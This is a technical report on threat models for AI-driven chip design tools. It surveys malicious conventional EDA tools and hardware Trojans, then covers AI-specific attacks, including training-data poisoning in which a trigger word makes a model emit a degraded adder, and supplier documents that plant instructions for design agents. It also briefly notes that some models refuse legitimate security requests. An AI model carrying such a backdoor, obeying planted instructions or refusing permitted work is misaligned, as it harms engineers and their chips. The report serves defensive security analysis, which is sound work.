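# Threat Modelling of AI Tools for Hardware Design

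## What is an AI chip-design tool, and what is a threat model?

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software that turns a chip specification into a layout a factory can make, and checks the design at each step. Engineers have depended on it for decades because nobody can place billions of transistors by hand. A conventional design tool follows only its code and settings, while an AI design tool also contains a trained model that makes predictions, writes design files or decides which other tools to run. A threat model for such a tool is a structured statement of what needs protection, who might attack it, which entry points they could use, and which assumptions apply.

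### From specification to silicon

An adder, for example, is the block inside a processor that sums two numbers. Its specification is a few lines of English requiring it to accept two 64-bit numbers and deliver their sum within one clock cycle. An engineer turns this into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the circuit as registers and the logic between them and is usually written in Verilog. The addition itself takes a single line, `assign sum = a + b;`, and a few more lines declare the inputs and hold the result.

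A simulator, such as Cadence's Xcelium or Siemens's Questa, then runs the code on test inputs and compares the sums with the right answers. If the adder took 8-bit numbers, there would be 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the simulator could try them all. Two 64-bit numbers give 2^128 pairs, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many for any simulator to try. Engineers therefore choose which inputs to test. They also use formal verification, in which a program such as Cadence's Jasper tries to prove that a property holds for every input, but this covers only the properties that someone has stated.

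Next, a synthesis tool translates the RTL code into a netlist, the list of logic gates and their connections. Adding one pair of bits takes about five gates, so the simplest 64-bit adder has around 320. That adder is slow because the last bit can't be computed until a carry has passed through all the others, so if the clock is fast the tool will use a larger, faster design. Either way, one line of code becomes several hundred gates that no person wrote and few people will read. Engineers therefore compare the RTL code and the netlist using equivalence checking, which tests mathematically whether two descriptions of a circuit behave identically.

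A physical design tool then creates the layout by giving each gate a position on the chip and drawing the wires between gates. Siemens's Aprisa does this, and Synopsys's Fusion Compiler does both this and the synthesis before it. The layout must then pass sign-off, the final checks that signals arrive in time, the shapes obey the factory's rules, and the drawn wires match the netlist. Siemens's Calibre does physical checks. After sign-off, a manufacturer such as TSMC makes the chip.

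### Why a flaw in silicon is so hard to correct

Nobody can edit the adder after it is manufactured. A software company can send out a patch the same week it finds a bug, but a flaw in the adder is built into the silicon and metal of every copy sold. The maker can sometimes work around the flaw in firmware or switch off the faulty feature. Otherwise, someone has to correct the layout, pay for another production run and replace the chips in the field. *HarmChip* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls such vulnerabilities near-impossible to patch after fabrication, which seems a little strong for flaws that firmware can work around but about right for a circuit as basic as an adder. For a sense of the timescale, *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes a TSMC manager saying that some customers hope to cut a chip's development time from 18 months to 12.

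This also makes deliberate sabotage of a chip attractive. A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a circuit, usually dormant until a rare condition (the trigger) sets off its effect (the payload). In the 64-bit adder, it could be a few extra gates that flip one bit of the sum whenever the first number has a particular value. A random test has a 1 in 2^64 chance of hitting that value, so at a billion tests a second, finding it would take nearly 600 years on average. If the Trojan is already in the RTL code, the synthesis tool will translate it into gates along with everything else, because it is part of the design the tool was given.

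### Three kinds of AI design tool

The oldest kind is a predictor or optimiser inside an otherwise conventional program. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, dates this phase to 2018–2023. Such a model might estimate, before any routing, where the wires around the adder will crowd together, or search for the tool settings that give the smallest or fastest result. Synopsys's DSO.ai, from 2020, used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Google's AlphaChip applied a similar method to placing blocks on a chip, and chips with its placements have gone to manufacture. The model outputs a number, a setting or a position, and the engineer still directs the process.

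Some AI tools are assistants that write code. An engineer asks for a 64-bit adder with a registered output, for example, and a language model returns Verilog, a test program, or a script that controls another tool. Synopsys added generative AI to its tools in 2023. Unlike a congestion estimate, the assistant's text can become part of the design itself, but a person is supposed to read it and decide whether to use it. Zang and colleagues rank tools from L0, fully manual design, to L4, full autonomy, with no separate level for a model that writes code and hands it to a person. A discussion of security should treat these assistants separately, because the person who reads the code is a safeguard that agents partly remove.

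Agents are the newest kind. The engineer sets a task and watches while the agent chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete it, such as running other tools and editing files. Given the adder's specification, an agent would write the RTL code and use the compiler's error messages to correct it until it compiles. Then it would run a simulation, check which sums were wrong, and revise the code again. Zang and colleagues describe these steps as two nested loops, a fast one that uses compiler messages and a slow one that uses simulation traces or formal proofs. Later in the design flow, an agent can write the scripts for synthesis and layout, read the timing report and try again with other settings.

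A product can change from one kind to another. Siemens's Fuse began in 2025 as a chat interface that let engineers control design tools in ordinary language. By March 2026, it had become a system that plans, coordinates and carries out multi-step work, according to *Tekoäly tuli piirisuunnitteluun kuin tilauksesta*, an article in the Finnish electronics publication ETN. Anyone with a threat model of the 2025 version would have needed a new one.

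### What the vendors sell in late 2026

Cadence announced its ChipStack AI Super Agent in February 2026. It writes RTL code and test programs, runs the tests and debugs the failures. Tom's Hardware's *Cadence embeds AI 'super agent' to assist engineers when designing EDA tools* explains that it sits between the engineer and the older programs, which it does not replace, and translates requests into tool commands. In April Cadence added InnoStack for physical design, ViraStack for analog and custom circuits, and AgentStack as a head agent over the others. On 26 October it announced Maestro, a set of models with extra training in chip design, to run underneath the agents. Tom's Hardware's *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* reports that the first Maestro models go to selected customers in the last quarter of 2026, and that ChipStack has been in early access since its launch. Cadence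 quotes one customer, the chip company Socionext, as deploying InnoStack in its production design environment.

Synopsys calls its agents AgentEngineer and the platform beneath them Autopilot. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that the platform launched on 28 September with seven specialised agents, with general availability due by the end of the year. *AI agents automate silicon-to-systems engineering workflows* (EE World Online) lists the agents' tasks, which include verification, analog layout and the assembly of stacked chips. Synopsys and OpenAI announced a joint project, GPT-Synopsys, two days after the launch. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) describes a specialised model that will operate Synopsys's tools directly. It has no release date. GPT-Synopsys will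 run on computers that OpenAI hosts, while Cadence's customers can run Maestro on their own machines and train it further on their own designs.

Siemens's Fuse coordinates at least nine of the company's design tools, and Siemens has a separate set of five agents for writing and verifying RTL code. Fuse also works with outside AI. ETN reports that an engineer can use Anthropic's Claude to start verification jobs in Questa and work with the results through MCP, a common interface that lets AI models call other software. In July, Siemens (2026) announced "self-verifying" workflows, in which the agents test their decisions against the older engines.

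Chip manufacturers are also supporting AI design tools. In November, TSMC presented an AI Design Kit, a package of process-specific rules and guidelines that AI agents from Cadence and Synopsys can use when they lay out a chip for TSMC's factories.

How autonomous these tools are depends on whose scale one uses. Cadence said in June that its agent had reached "Level 5", which it defines as taking a design from specification to verification "with minimal human intervention". *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes a Cadence director who later called the demonstration "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and put most of the technology at "advanced Level 4". Synopsys claimed L4 in March for its path from specification to RTL code, and later L5 for its long-running agents. Synopsys (2026) describes work it showed with Nvidia in July as "fully autonomous",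 but the company also insists that human engineers must always stay in the loop. Siemens uses no numbered levels. None of the vendors' levels matches the L0 to L4 scale of Zang and colleagues, whose top level means a whole design flow with no human intervention. At the end of 2025, they knew of no agent built on a language model that had taken an industrial-grade chip to the factory that way. The vendors' levels are best read as marketing, and Tom's Hardware reaches roughly the same verdict.

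The speed claims warrant the same caution, because every figure in the table comes from a vendor or from a customer quoted in a vendor's press release.

| Company | Claim | What it measures | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times faster; five weeks to under a day | One round of RTL validation at Nvidia | Not stated |
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times faster | Time to validated RTL code, against its own flow without agents | Synopsys |
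| Synopsys | 2 times faster, up to 5 in select cases | Specification to verified RTL code, against a team's four to six months | Synopsys |
| Siemens | More than 10 times faster | Characterisation of a cell library (the timing and power of each standard gate) | Siemens |
| Altera | About 10 times "in some areas" | Verification effort with Cadence's agent | Altera |
| Fujitsu | 10% to 30% | Productivity in writing RTL code with Synopsys's agents | Fujitsu |

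The baselines differ too much to rank the products from these numbers. Synopsys (2026) also reports cutting debugging cycle time by up to 40%, based on "initial results" from a workflow that AMD was evaluating. AMD endorsed the work but published no analysis. Siemens gave more detail about a test of its circuit-board agents, which it presented in Munich in November. Product manager David Wiens says in ETN's *Siemens puristi viikkojen verifiointityön tunteihin* that the agents checked 112 fast signal channels in a few hours, compared with an estimated three to four weeks by the usual method. He adds that Siemens's own experts ran the test, that no customer has comparable measurements yet, and that the result does not carry over to every design.

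For a threat model, the speed matters less than the permissions. Even if all these figures are inflated, AI models inside chip companies can now start design tools, read their output and change design files.

### The vocabulary of threat modelling

An asset is whatever needs protection. A chip company's obvious assets are the confidentiality of its design IP (the reusable circuit blocks it owns, and the files that describe them) and the integrity of the design, meaning that the chip does what the engineers intended and nothing more. The adversary is the person or organisation that wants to harm the asset, and a useful description covers what they can do as well as what they want. An entry point is a place where the adversary can insert, change or extract something, and the attack surface is the set of all entry points. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties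 or components that are not equally trustworthy, for example where a supplier's file arrives on a company's design server.

According to Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, engineers first identify the assets, because they cannot say what counts as a threat until they have done so. If they do this late, fixes tend to come after manufacture, when they cost far more. Threat modelling then turns the list of assets into scenarios involving an adversary, and these scenarios become tests.

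Their worked example shows how much depends on the assumptions. It concerns one block of NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator from Nvidia. The block receives configuration requests and forwards them to the accelerator's other parts. The assets include the data in those requests and the logic that decides where each one goes. The adversary is any untrusted component that can reach the block, and the entry point is the port where the requests come in. An automated workflow of AI agents drew up the threat model and the tests. In simulation the block accepted all 31 test requests and forwarded 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had the right to make them. (The last one went to an address with nothing behind it.)

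This hole may be less serious than it looks, because Hasan and colleagues claim only that the block has no check of its own. In a finished chip, another circuit may filter the requests before they arrive, in which case the adversary never reaches the port. Whether the block is vulnerable depends on an assumption about its surroundings, and a threat model has to make that assumption explicit.

Hasan and colleagues model a circuit. The same terms apply to the tool that designs the circuit, but they refer to different things. Suppose an agent is building the adder into a larger chip and reads the documentation of a block from an outside supplier. The assets are the company's unpublished RTL code and the correctness of the adder. The adversary might be a dishonest employee of the supplier, the documentation is an entry point, and the trust boundary lies where the supplier's files meet the company's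 own. One might assume that the factory and the company's own engineers are honest. Dropping either assumption produces a different threat model, probably with different defences.

### Mistakes, misuse and attacks on the tool

People often run together three questions about AI design tools, and the answers have little to do with each other.

One question is whether the tool produces flawed designs by mistake, which it does at least sometimes. Lee Harrison of Siemens told an audience in Finland in October 2026 that the company had already seen design projects in which AI itself caused errors, ETN reports, but he gave no count. His colleague Wiens makes the general point that generative AI can give incorrect answers. No adversary is involved here. The model has misinterpreted the specification, or has written an adder that drops the carry in some corner case, and the remedies are better models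 and more testing.

Another question is whether a malicious user can misuse the tool. In this case, the user is the adversary and the tool follows their instructions. Wang and colleagues built the HarmChip benchmark to measure this and found that language models differ greatly in how often they refuse harmful hardware requests. Some models also refuse legitimate security requests from engineers.

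The remaining question is whether someone can attack the tool itself. Here the user is honest and is the victim, and the adversary is a third party who has gained access to the training data, the model file, or something the tool reads while it works. For example, an engineer who asks for an ordinary adder might receive one with a few extra gates, or might receive a correct adder while the confidential code around it leaks.

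The three are easy to confuse because an engineer who finds a wrong gate in the netlist usually cannot tell from the gate how it got there. But defences against one do little against another. A high average score on a set of test designs is good evidence that a model rarely makes mistakes, but almost no evidence about whether it misbehaves only on inputs an attacker has chosen. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help an honest engineer, because the engineer's request is harmless.

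The rest of this report focuses on attacks on the tool. It also covers mistakes when an agent has enough authority to do serious damage without an attacker, because the limits on its permissions must address both cases. A conventional design tool without an AI model can also be malicious, and researchers developed threat models for that case first.

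## What did threat models of conventional design tools cover?

The classic example of a tool that corrupts what it builds comes from software. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described altering a C compiler, which translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. When the altered compiler translated the Unix login program, the resulting program accepted each user's real password and also a password known to Thompson. The login program's source code was unchanged, so nobody could find the backdoor by reading it.

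A careful reader could still have found the change in the compiler's source code. Thompson therefore added a second change, which took effect whenever the compiler translated a copy of itself. He could then restore the original source code, and every new compiler built from it would still contain both changes. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who rely on an untrusted tool to translate it. He added that any program that handles other programs would have worked as well as a compiler, and that the lower the level of the program, the harder the change would be to detect.

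A synthesis tool fits this description. A dishonest vendor wouldn't need Thompson's self-copying trick, because commercial EDA tools generally ship as compiled programs without source code. But chip designers routinely check the synthesis tool's output with a separate equivalence checker, a protection that Thompson's victims lacked. Research on malicious EDA tools is largely about how much this kind of checking can catch.

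### Who would corrupt a design tool?

*CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019) sets out an unusually full threat model for conventional tools. (CAD, or computer-aided design, here means the same as EDA.) One adversary is a tool vendor. The leading vendors also develop design IP, so they sometimes compete with their customers and have a reason to sabotage them. Such a vendor would make a rival's chip a little slower or less reliable rather than make it fail completely, because the customer would notice a complete failure and the whole industry would lose trust in the tools. The other adversary is a state that forces a vendor in its territory to ship tools that put backdoors into another country's chips.

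Many customers use the same tool, so a malicious tool needs a trigger for its attack. Basu and colleagues describe two modes of operation. If the attacker has an insider at the design house, the insider can activate a hidden switch in the tool, like the undocumented switches that vendors' engineers leave in their programs for debugging. Without an insider, the tool has to search each design for a pattern worth attacking, such as the repeated rounds of the AES encryption algorithm.

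Polian, Becker and Regazzoni, in *Trojans in Early Design Steps*, consider both of these adversaries unlikely. A large vendor that got caught would lose its customers, who would build their own tools or support open-source ones. If a state pressured a vendor, foreign companies would drop the vendor and foreign governments would pay for national alternatives. This seems right, but it assumes that someone would eventually find the Trojan and trace it to the tool. The deterrent is much weaker if a Trojan can pass every check in the design flow.

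Polian and colleagues consider an ordinary computer break-in more realistic. The intruder enters the network of the company that uses the tool and replaces the genuine program with a malicious version. EDA programs consist of modules that users configure and control with scripts, so the intruder might only need to replace one module or change the default settings, rather than write a whole synthesis tool. With the same access, the intruder could also swap a supplier's circuit blocks for malicious copies or stop the verification software from running.

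The research organisation MITRE lists a similar scenario in its public catalogue of attack patterns. In *Infiltration of Hardware Development Environment*, an attacker emails a malicious attachment to someone at a chip maker, then moves from that person's computer to the design system next to it. MITRE rates the likelihood as low and the severity as high. The attack works only if the company handles email or removable media on its design computers or adjacent machines, and if the attacker knows something about the development environment.

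Basu and colleagues exclude this scenario from their threat model, which leaves out tools altered by malware or a malicious operating system. Their experiments still apply to a break-in, since a corrupted tool does the same damage whoever corrupted it. Their main recommendation, that companies design with one vendor's tools and verify with another's, applies less well. It makes sense if a single vendor is dishonest, but an intruder on the design network might be able to alter both vendors' tools.

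### What a malicious tool needs

Thompson knew which program he wanted to attack, but a malicious EDA tool has to work on designs its author has never seen, with no second attempt if the first fails. Polian and colleagues divide the task into recognising a suitable target, generating a payload and hiding the result.

To steal a secret encryption key, a malicious tool must first find the encryption block among the other circuits. It could then replace a memory in that block with a slightly larger one and store the key in the extra cells. It must also get the change past the engineers' tests, for example by substituting test programs that never activate the Trojan. Polian and colleagues thought a tool with all these abilities would be dangerous, but they believed nobody had yet explored in detail how to build one. Basu and colleagues later demonstrated several payloads and ways to insert them.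 They did not report testing how reliably a tool could recognise targets in unfamiliar designs, so an attack without an insider remains partly hypothetical.

Polian and colleagues also say that a check can find a Trojan if it compares a description of the circuit from before the Trojan's insertion with one from after it, whether the Trojan came from a tool or from a supplier's circuit block. If the netlist contains a Trojan but the RTL code is clean, comparing the two can reveal it. If the RTL code already contains the Trojan, engineers must compare it with the specification, which is often incomplete. If someone has tampered with the specification itself, engineers can only compare it with their own understanding of what the chip is for.

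### CAD-Base's experiments

Basu and colleagues rate attacks at seven stages of chip design on practicality, scalability, stealth and impact. An attack is practical if the attacker can launch it alone, and scalable if it also works on large designs. They judge every attack scalable, so the table leaves that rating out. Stealth is how hard the attack is to detect, and impact is how much harm it does. The last column summarises their reasoning about the checks that follow.

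| Design stage | Practicality | Stealthy | Impact | Would a later check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level synthesis | High | Yes | High | Not in the usual flow |
| Verification | High | Yes | High | No |
| Logic synthesis | High | No | Low | Yes, equivalence checking |
| Placement and routing | High | Yes | High | No, because nobody compares two of the output files |
| Timing analysis | Low | Yes | Medium | No |
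| Post-silicon validation | Low | Yes | Low | No |
| Manufacturing test | Low | Yes | Low | No |

High-level synthesis is an optional step before the ones described for the adder. An engineer writes a program in C or a similar language, and the tool turns it into RTL code. Basu and colleagues altered Bambu, an open-source tool of this kind, so that it added a backdoor to a set of standard test designs. The circuits contained adders and multipliers that were idle during some clock cycles, and the backdoor used them to compute a wrong result. A particular sequence of inputs activated it, and at all other times the outputs were correct. The added area was at most 13%, not counting on-chip memory, and under 5% on average. (The accompanying chart has an axis that only goes up to 3%, so the 13% may be an error.)

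They also attacked a circuit for AES with a 192-bit key, which encrypts data in 12 rounds. With eight rounds or fewer, known methods can recover the key. The altered tool changed the round counter so that, once the Trojan was activated, the counter went up by two and the circuit did only six rounds. This added less than 2% to the circuit's area. Later equivalence checks would not catch either attack, because they treat the RTL code as correct and the Trojan is already in it. A formal comparison of the C program with the RTL code could help, but Basu and colleagues did not consider the available methods well established.

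An altered verification tool fails to report a Trojan that someone else has put in the chip. Basu and colleagues used SymbiYosys, an open-source bounded model checker, which does formal verification over a limited number of clock cycles. When it explored four or five cycles, it found the Trojans in two AES circuits and in a design based on the ARM Cortex-M0, a commercial processor. At three cycles, it missed all of them. In the AES example they describe in detail, a sequence of four inputs triggers the Trojan, so a three-cycle search ends too early. A malicious tool could therefore hide the Trojan by searching one cycle fewer than the engineer asked for.

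Two Trojans in another processor went undetected even with a limit of five cycles, because activating them takes more than 100. If its limit is too low, a tool that hasn't been tampered with misses the same Trojans as a malicious one, and an engineer who sees only the word "passed" can't tell the difference.

A shorter running time can suggest that the tool has checked fewer cycles than requested. Checking three cycles instead of four cut the time from 47 seconds to 27 for the Cortex-M0, and from 27 to 19 for one of the AES circuits. But a malicious tool could wait before reporting its result. Basu and colleagues propose a better test, in which engineers add a deliberate error that appears only in the last cycle they asked for. If the tool reports no error, it has stopped early. They don't report the overhead, though it should be small. The test would not expose a tool that shortens the search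 only for selected security properties, a possibility they also mention.

Logic synthesis, the step from RTL code to netlist, is a poor place for an attack. The example is a small control circuit that stores its three states in two bits, which leaves one of the four possible combinations unused. A malicious tool can turn this combination into an extra state, or add a transition that the RTL code never defined, and so create a shortcut to a state that should be hard to reach. This added 14% to the circuit's area. In a complete design flow, the equivalence checker finds the unauthorised transition, so the attacks that earlier researchers presented as successful work only when the synthesis tool is considered alone.

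The attack can still survive if the equivalence checker is also malicious, or if the RTL code marks some values as "don't care" and the checker accepts any value in their place. Basu and colleagues consider such code non-standard in commercial design and say that other tools flag it.

The attacks in the table's last rows involve tools that measure or test the design. For timing analysis, Basu and colleagues could not alter Synopsys's PrimeTime, so they gave it a false library, the file that lists each gate type's delay. They changed the delays of two gate types, in one case from 0.82 to 0.12. The tool then misjudged which signal paths were critical, and the tests derived from its output missed more chips with small delay faults. This also supports Polian and colleagues' point about settings, because the program was genuine and only a file it read was false.

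The effects on testing were smaller. An altered version of Atalanta, which generates test patterns for finished chips, reduced the share of possible faults that the tests cover by at most 1.17%. Another tool selects which internal signals to record during post-silicon validation, when engineers look for design errors in the first manufactured chips. Replacing two of the 32 selected signals made the recording at most 3.8% less effective for reconstructing the unrecorded ones. Nobody routinely checks the output of these tools, so such small losses would probably go unnoticed. But the tools can only leave faults undiscovered, so an attacker would also need an accomplice at the factory to get a Trojan into the chip.

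### Would layout checks expose a malicious layout tool?

Polian and colleagues call Trojans inserted during layout "perhaps the least problematic threat", but Basu and colleagues rate the impact of placement and routing as high and say current design flows would not detect such a Trojan. Their disagreement is about which files the engineers compare.

Basu and colleagues tested two ways to damage a chip through its layout. In the first, they placed artificial obstacles in the layout so that Cadence's Encounter had to run certain wires close together, where a signal switching on one wire can disturb its neighbour. The number of wire pairs at risk rose in every design they tried. In the second, they removed 38 pairs of the vertical connections that carry power through the layers of a Cortex-M0. Parts of the processor received too low a voltage, which can slow the gates down or make them fail.

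Sign-off checks are meant to find these problems, and Synopsys's PrimeRail did show the low-voltage areas when Basu and colleagues gave it the damaged layout. A malicious tool would therefore have to keep the damaged version away from the check. According to Basu and colleagues, it can do this because a layout tool produces two netlists. Engineers use one for timing analysis and formal verification, and the other for comparison with the layout and for manufacture. They assume the two are identical because both come from the same database, and they don't compare them. A malicious tool could put the damage, or a complete Trojan, only in the manufacturing netlist.

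The experiments demonstrate the electrical damage but not the deception, because Basu and colleagues do not report passing a doctored pair of netlists through a full set of sign-off checks. Still, the argument is plausible, and it explains why Polian and colleagues, who rely on the layout-versus-schematic check, reach a different conclusion. That check establishes that the layout matches a netlist. It will reveal a Trojan if engineers use the netlist they have already verified. But if they use one that the malicious tool has just produced, the layout and the netlist will match because both contain the same Trojan.

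Basu and colleagues recommend the obvious remedy, an equivalence check between the two netlists. They also say that no software can recover a netlist from a finished layout, which is puzzling because a layout-versus-schematic check has to recover the circuit's connections to compare them. An equivalence check covers only the logic and would not detect missing power connections, so the design house would also have to run its electrical checks on the exact file it sends to the factory.

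The same problem exists for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the buyer sets by loading a configuration file called a bitstream. *Malicious LUT* (Krieg et al., 2016) presents a Trojan that behaves as the specification requires until the layout tool writes this file, after which the payload is always active. Simulation and equivalence checking before that point cannot find it, because the design is still equivalent to its specification.

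Krieg and colleagues hide the trigger in a lookup table, a small memory that an FPGA uses in place of logic gates. A table with four inputs has 16 entries. If all four inputs carry the same signal, the circuit can only reach two of them, the entry for all 0s and the entry for all 1s. The other 14 don't affect the circuit's behaviour, and the researchers use them to encode the trigger.

Corbett, writing for Engineers Australia, reports a commentator's view that only a formal comparison of the final design with the bitstream would catch this. Most outsiders can't make that comparison, because FPGA makers don't publish their bitstream formats. Researchers later did so for the iCE40 family of FPGAs. Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner then showed in *Malicious Routing* how to evade such checks too. Their attack leaves the Trojan still unconnected in the bitstream, so it stays dormant there too.

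### What the defences cost

Few of the proposed defences come with a figure for their overhead. Basu and colleagues cite one for a defence against the attack on logic synthesis, which works by protecting the control circuit's undefined states and transitions. This defence adds around 90% more hardware, which they reasonably call unrealistic. It also seems unnecessary, since ordinary equivalence checking catches the same attack without adding area.

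Another defence, FANCI, searches a design for logic that almost never affects the output. Basu and colleagues cite findings that it flags between 1% and 8% of the nodes in a circuit, sometimes when there is no Trojan. In a circuit with a million nodes, engineers would have to check 10,000 to 80,000 of them. FANCI works on RTL code or a netlist, so it does not help if the Trojan first appears in the layout.

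These papers don't give a price for using tools from two vendors, although a second set of licences is presumably expensive. Basu and colleagues also acknowledge that if the two tools give different results, the engineers know that something is wrong but not which tool to trust.

### Honest tools and malicious files

The threat models described so far assume that someone has corrupted the tool. In more recent work, the tool is genuine and the attacker supplies a file for it to read.

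In *Lost in Translation*, Solt and Razavi (2025) looked for cases where an EDA tool translates RTL code incorrectly. They generated random circuits, ran them in several simulators and compared the outputs. If two simulators gave different results for the same circuit, at least one had a bug. They found 31 new bugs, 20 of them translation errors, in four popular open-source tools: Icarus Verilog, Verilator, Yosys and CXXRTL.

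An attacker can use such an error to hide a backdoor. The summary of *Lost in Translation* on Solt's website describes a piece of circuit that should always output 0 but outputs 1 because of the translation bug. Someone who analyses the code according to the rules of the language will conclude that anything connected to this signal stays switched off, when it is actually on after translation. Solt and Razavi used this to hide a backdoor in a local copy of CVA6, an open-source processor. They assume an attacker who contributes to the design, or to one of the tools that process it, and who needs no help from a vendor.

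*HeisenTrojans* (Mavurapu, Shan and colleagues, 2023) describes a file that attacks the computer running the design tool. The adversary is a supplier who sends a circuit block, a set of test inputs or a script. The circuit is harmless, so hardware checks find nothing wrong. But when a vulnerable tool opens the file, the attacker can run commands on the design house's machine. Mavurapu and colleagues tested six open-source tools with large numbers of mutated files and found 37 bugs. They judged 12 exploitable and built a full demonstration for one, which only printed a message.

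Their breakdown supports exploitable bugs in at most four of the six tools, not the five (83%) they claim, because the only crashes it lists for ABC and Z3 are ones they mark as not exploitable. Both studies cover only open-source tools, so they don't establish how common such bugs are in commercial ones. They still fill a gap in the older threat models. Polian and colleagues assume an intruder who can replace a design tool, and a malicious file from a supplier could be how that intruder gets in.

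### Sabotage came first, theft second

Most of this research is about malicious changes to the chip. *Supply Chain Attack Framework and Attack Patterns* (Miller, 2013), a MITRE report for the US Department of Defense, lists 41 ways to insert something malicious during a system's development or supply. It includes attacks that alter compilers or FPGA programming tools, but leaves out intellectual property theft. Basu and colleagues also focus on sabotage and backdoors.

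*Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (Areno, 2020), an Intel white paper, lists 19 types of attack, four of which apply to the design stage: insiders, design tools, third-party plug-ins and attacks on the design network. A malicious design tool might insert a Trojan. It might also send confidential design files to an outside server as soon as the company installs it. Areno notes that many plug-ins have no digital signature, so an attacker could replace one during download. The white paper contains no experiments or estimates of likelihood. Its main contribution is to treat design tools, plug-ins and the design network as separate entry points.

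All of these threat models assume that a tool's behaviour depends on its code, its settings and the files it reads, so an attacker has to change one of these or find a bug. Some simple precautions are therefore useful, such as checking downloads and updates for tampering, which MITRE recommends. This would expose a program that an intruder had replaced in transit, but not one that the vendor had corrupted before release. A trained model complicates the assumption, because nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its code.

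### Has it ever happened?

None of these works documents a real case of a malicious or compromised chip-design tool. Areno gives real-world examples for most types of attack, but the examples for design tools are malware for AutoCAD, a general drawing program, and a dissertation on Thompson's compiler problem. Basu and colleagues corrupted the tools or imitated the effect with scripts and altered files. Polian and colleagues knew of no fully documented Trojan from a chip factory either, although factories have received far more attention. They say that one suspected backdoor in a military chip turned out to be an undocumented feature for testing.

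Compilers are the nearest parallel, and the evidence here comes from informal sources. The blog post *Ken Thompson* (jpluimers, 2016) mentions a virus that infected the compiler of the Delphi programming system in 2009. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes, reports that Thompson later confirmed carrying out his attack inside his own organisation, where a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself.

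The lack of known cases is hard to interpret. It fits the view of Polian and colleagues that vendors have too much to lose, and perhaps attackers have easier ways to reach their goals. But it is also roughly what one would expect if such attacks had succeeded, since the most dangerous ones in *CAD-Base* are those that no later tool would report. A design house that receives a slightly larger netlist from a synthesis tool has no obvious reason to be suspicious, whereas Thompson's colleague could notice that a file was growing.

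## What changes when a design tool contains an AI model?

An AI design tool is still a program, so most attacks on conventional tools apply to it too. The model also gives people with no connection to the vendor or the design house ways to attack the tool. If a model learns from public Verilog code, anyone who publishes Verilog has some chance of influencing it. If an agent reads a supplier's manual while it works, whoever wrote the manual can slip in instructions for the agent.

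Four of the six points in the table are mostly differences of degree. Conventional tools already run scripts, open files from strangers, send data to their vendors and sometimes give different results on different runs, so the older threat models need only a few extra lines to cover most of what changes in these four. The other two points, which help an outside attacker most, are more than differences of degree.

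| | Conventional design tool | AI design tool | Who can exploit the change | New in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What defines its behaviour | Code and settings | Also the model's weights, which depend on its training data | Anyone whose files reach the training data | Yes |
| What can act as a command | Scripts, settings and some documented directives | Potentially any text the model reads | Anyone who writes such a text | Yes |
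| Whether a run is repeatable | Usually, with the same version, files and settings | Often not, especially with a hosted model | An attacker who is already in and wants to stay hidden | No |
| Who supplies the parts | The vendor and the makers of plug-ins and libraries | Also the suppliers of data, base model, fine-tuning, retrieval store and connectors | Any of these suppliers, or an intruder at one | Mostly not |
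| What leaves the company | Licence checks, crash reports, selected test cases | With a hosted model, design material in ordinary requests | The model's host, or an intruder there | Mostly not |
| How much authority it has | One job, or the commands in a script | An agent chooses its own series of actions | Anyone who can influence the choice | Partly |

Not all of these differences apply to every AI tool. Training data matter for a tool that predicts wire congestion, because they shape its weights. But the tool only reads a netlist and returns numbers, so text in a supplier's manual can't affect it.

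### Training data in place of code

The engineers who wrote a synthesis tool can, at least in principle, explain why it built a slow adder by finding the code responsible and comparing it with the previous release. When a language model writes the adder, the result depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its examples well. No single weight contains a rule about adders. Because the weights depend on the training examples, an attacker can change what the model does by changing those examples, without any access to the vendor's computers.

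*LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, in which a rare word such as "secure" or "robust" in the engineer's request triggers the corrupted model to supply a simple, slow adder instead of a fast one. The slow adder still gives correct sums, so it would pass a functional test.

How easily an outsider can corrupt a model's training data depends on where the data comes from. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (Wang, Alrahis et al., 2024) lists the sources for about 30 early projects. VeriGen's developers trained the model to write Verilog using 400 megabytes of code from GitHub, where anyone can publish code, and from textbooks. Nvidia trained its ChipNeMo assistant partly on an internal database, which an attacker could corrupt only with an insider's help or by breaking in. Even when the data is public,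 an attack can succeed only if the people assembling the training set collect the attacker's file and fail to filter it out.

Customers already cannot read a commercial tool's source code, and Zang and colleagues call commercial EDA engines black boxes, so adding an AI model changes little about what customers can inspect. The change is larger for the vendor, which can review its own code but has no equivalent way to review weights. Mike Borza, a security scientist at Synopsys, is more hopeful. He says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Agentic AI* that the people who build models have tools for seeing how a model reached an answer, although users generally don't. But a vendor can explain one answer without knowing what the model will do with a trigger that nobody thought to test.

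Borza also defends the vendors' training data in Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Becomes Much Bigger Issue For AI/ML Chips, Tools*. Synopsys trains its AI tools on designs it has collected over many years, and few people have access to those designs. He argues that someone would very probably notice if the data were corrupted, though he doesn't claim that corruption is impossible. This is a good defence of an optimiser like DSO.ai, but it is weaker for a code-writing assistant built on another company's language model, because the EDA vendor controls only the last part of the training.

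### Which text counts as a command?

Conventional tools run scripts and act on certain comments in Verilog code. For example, the comment `// synopsys translate_off` makes a synthesis tool skip the lines that follow. A supplier could misuse it to make the simulated circuit differ from the manufactured one.

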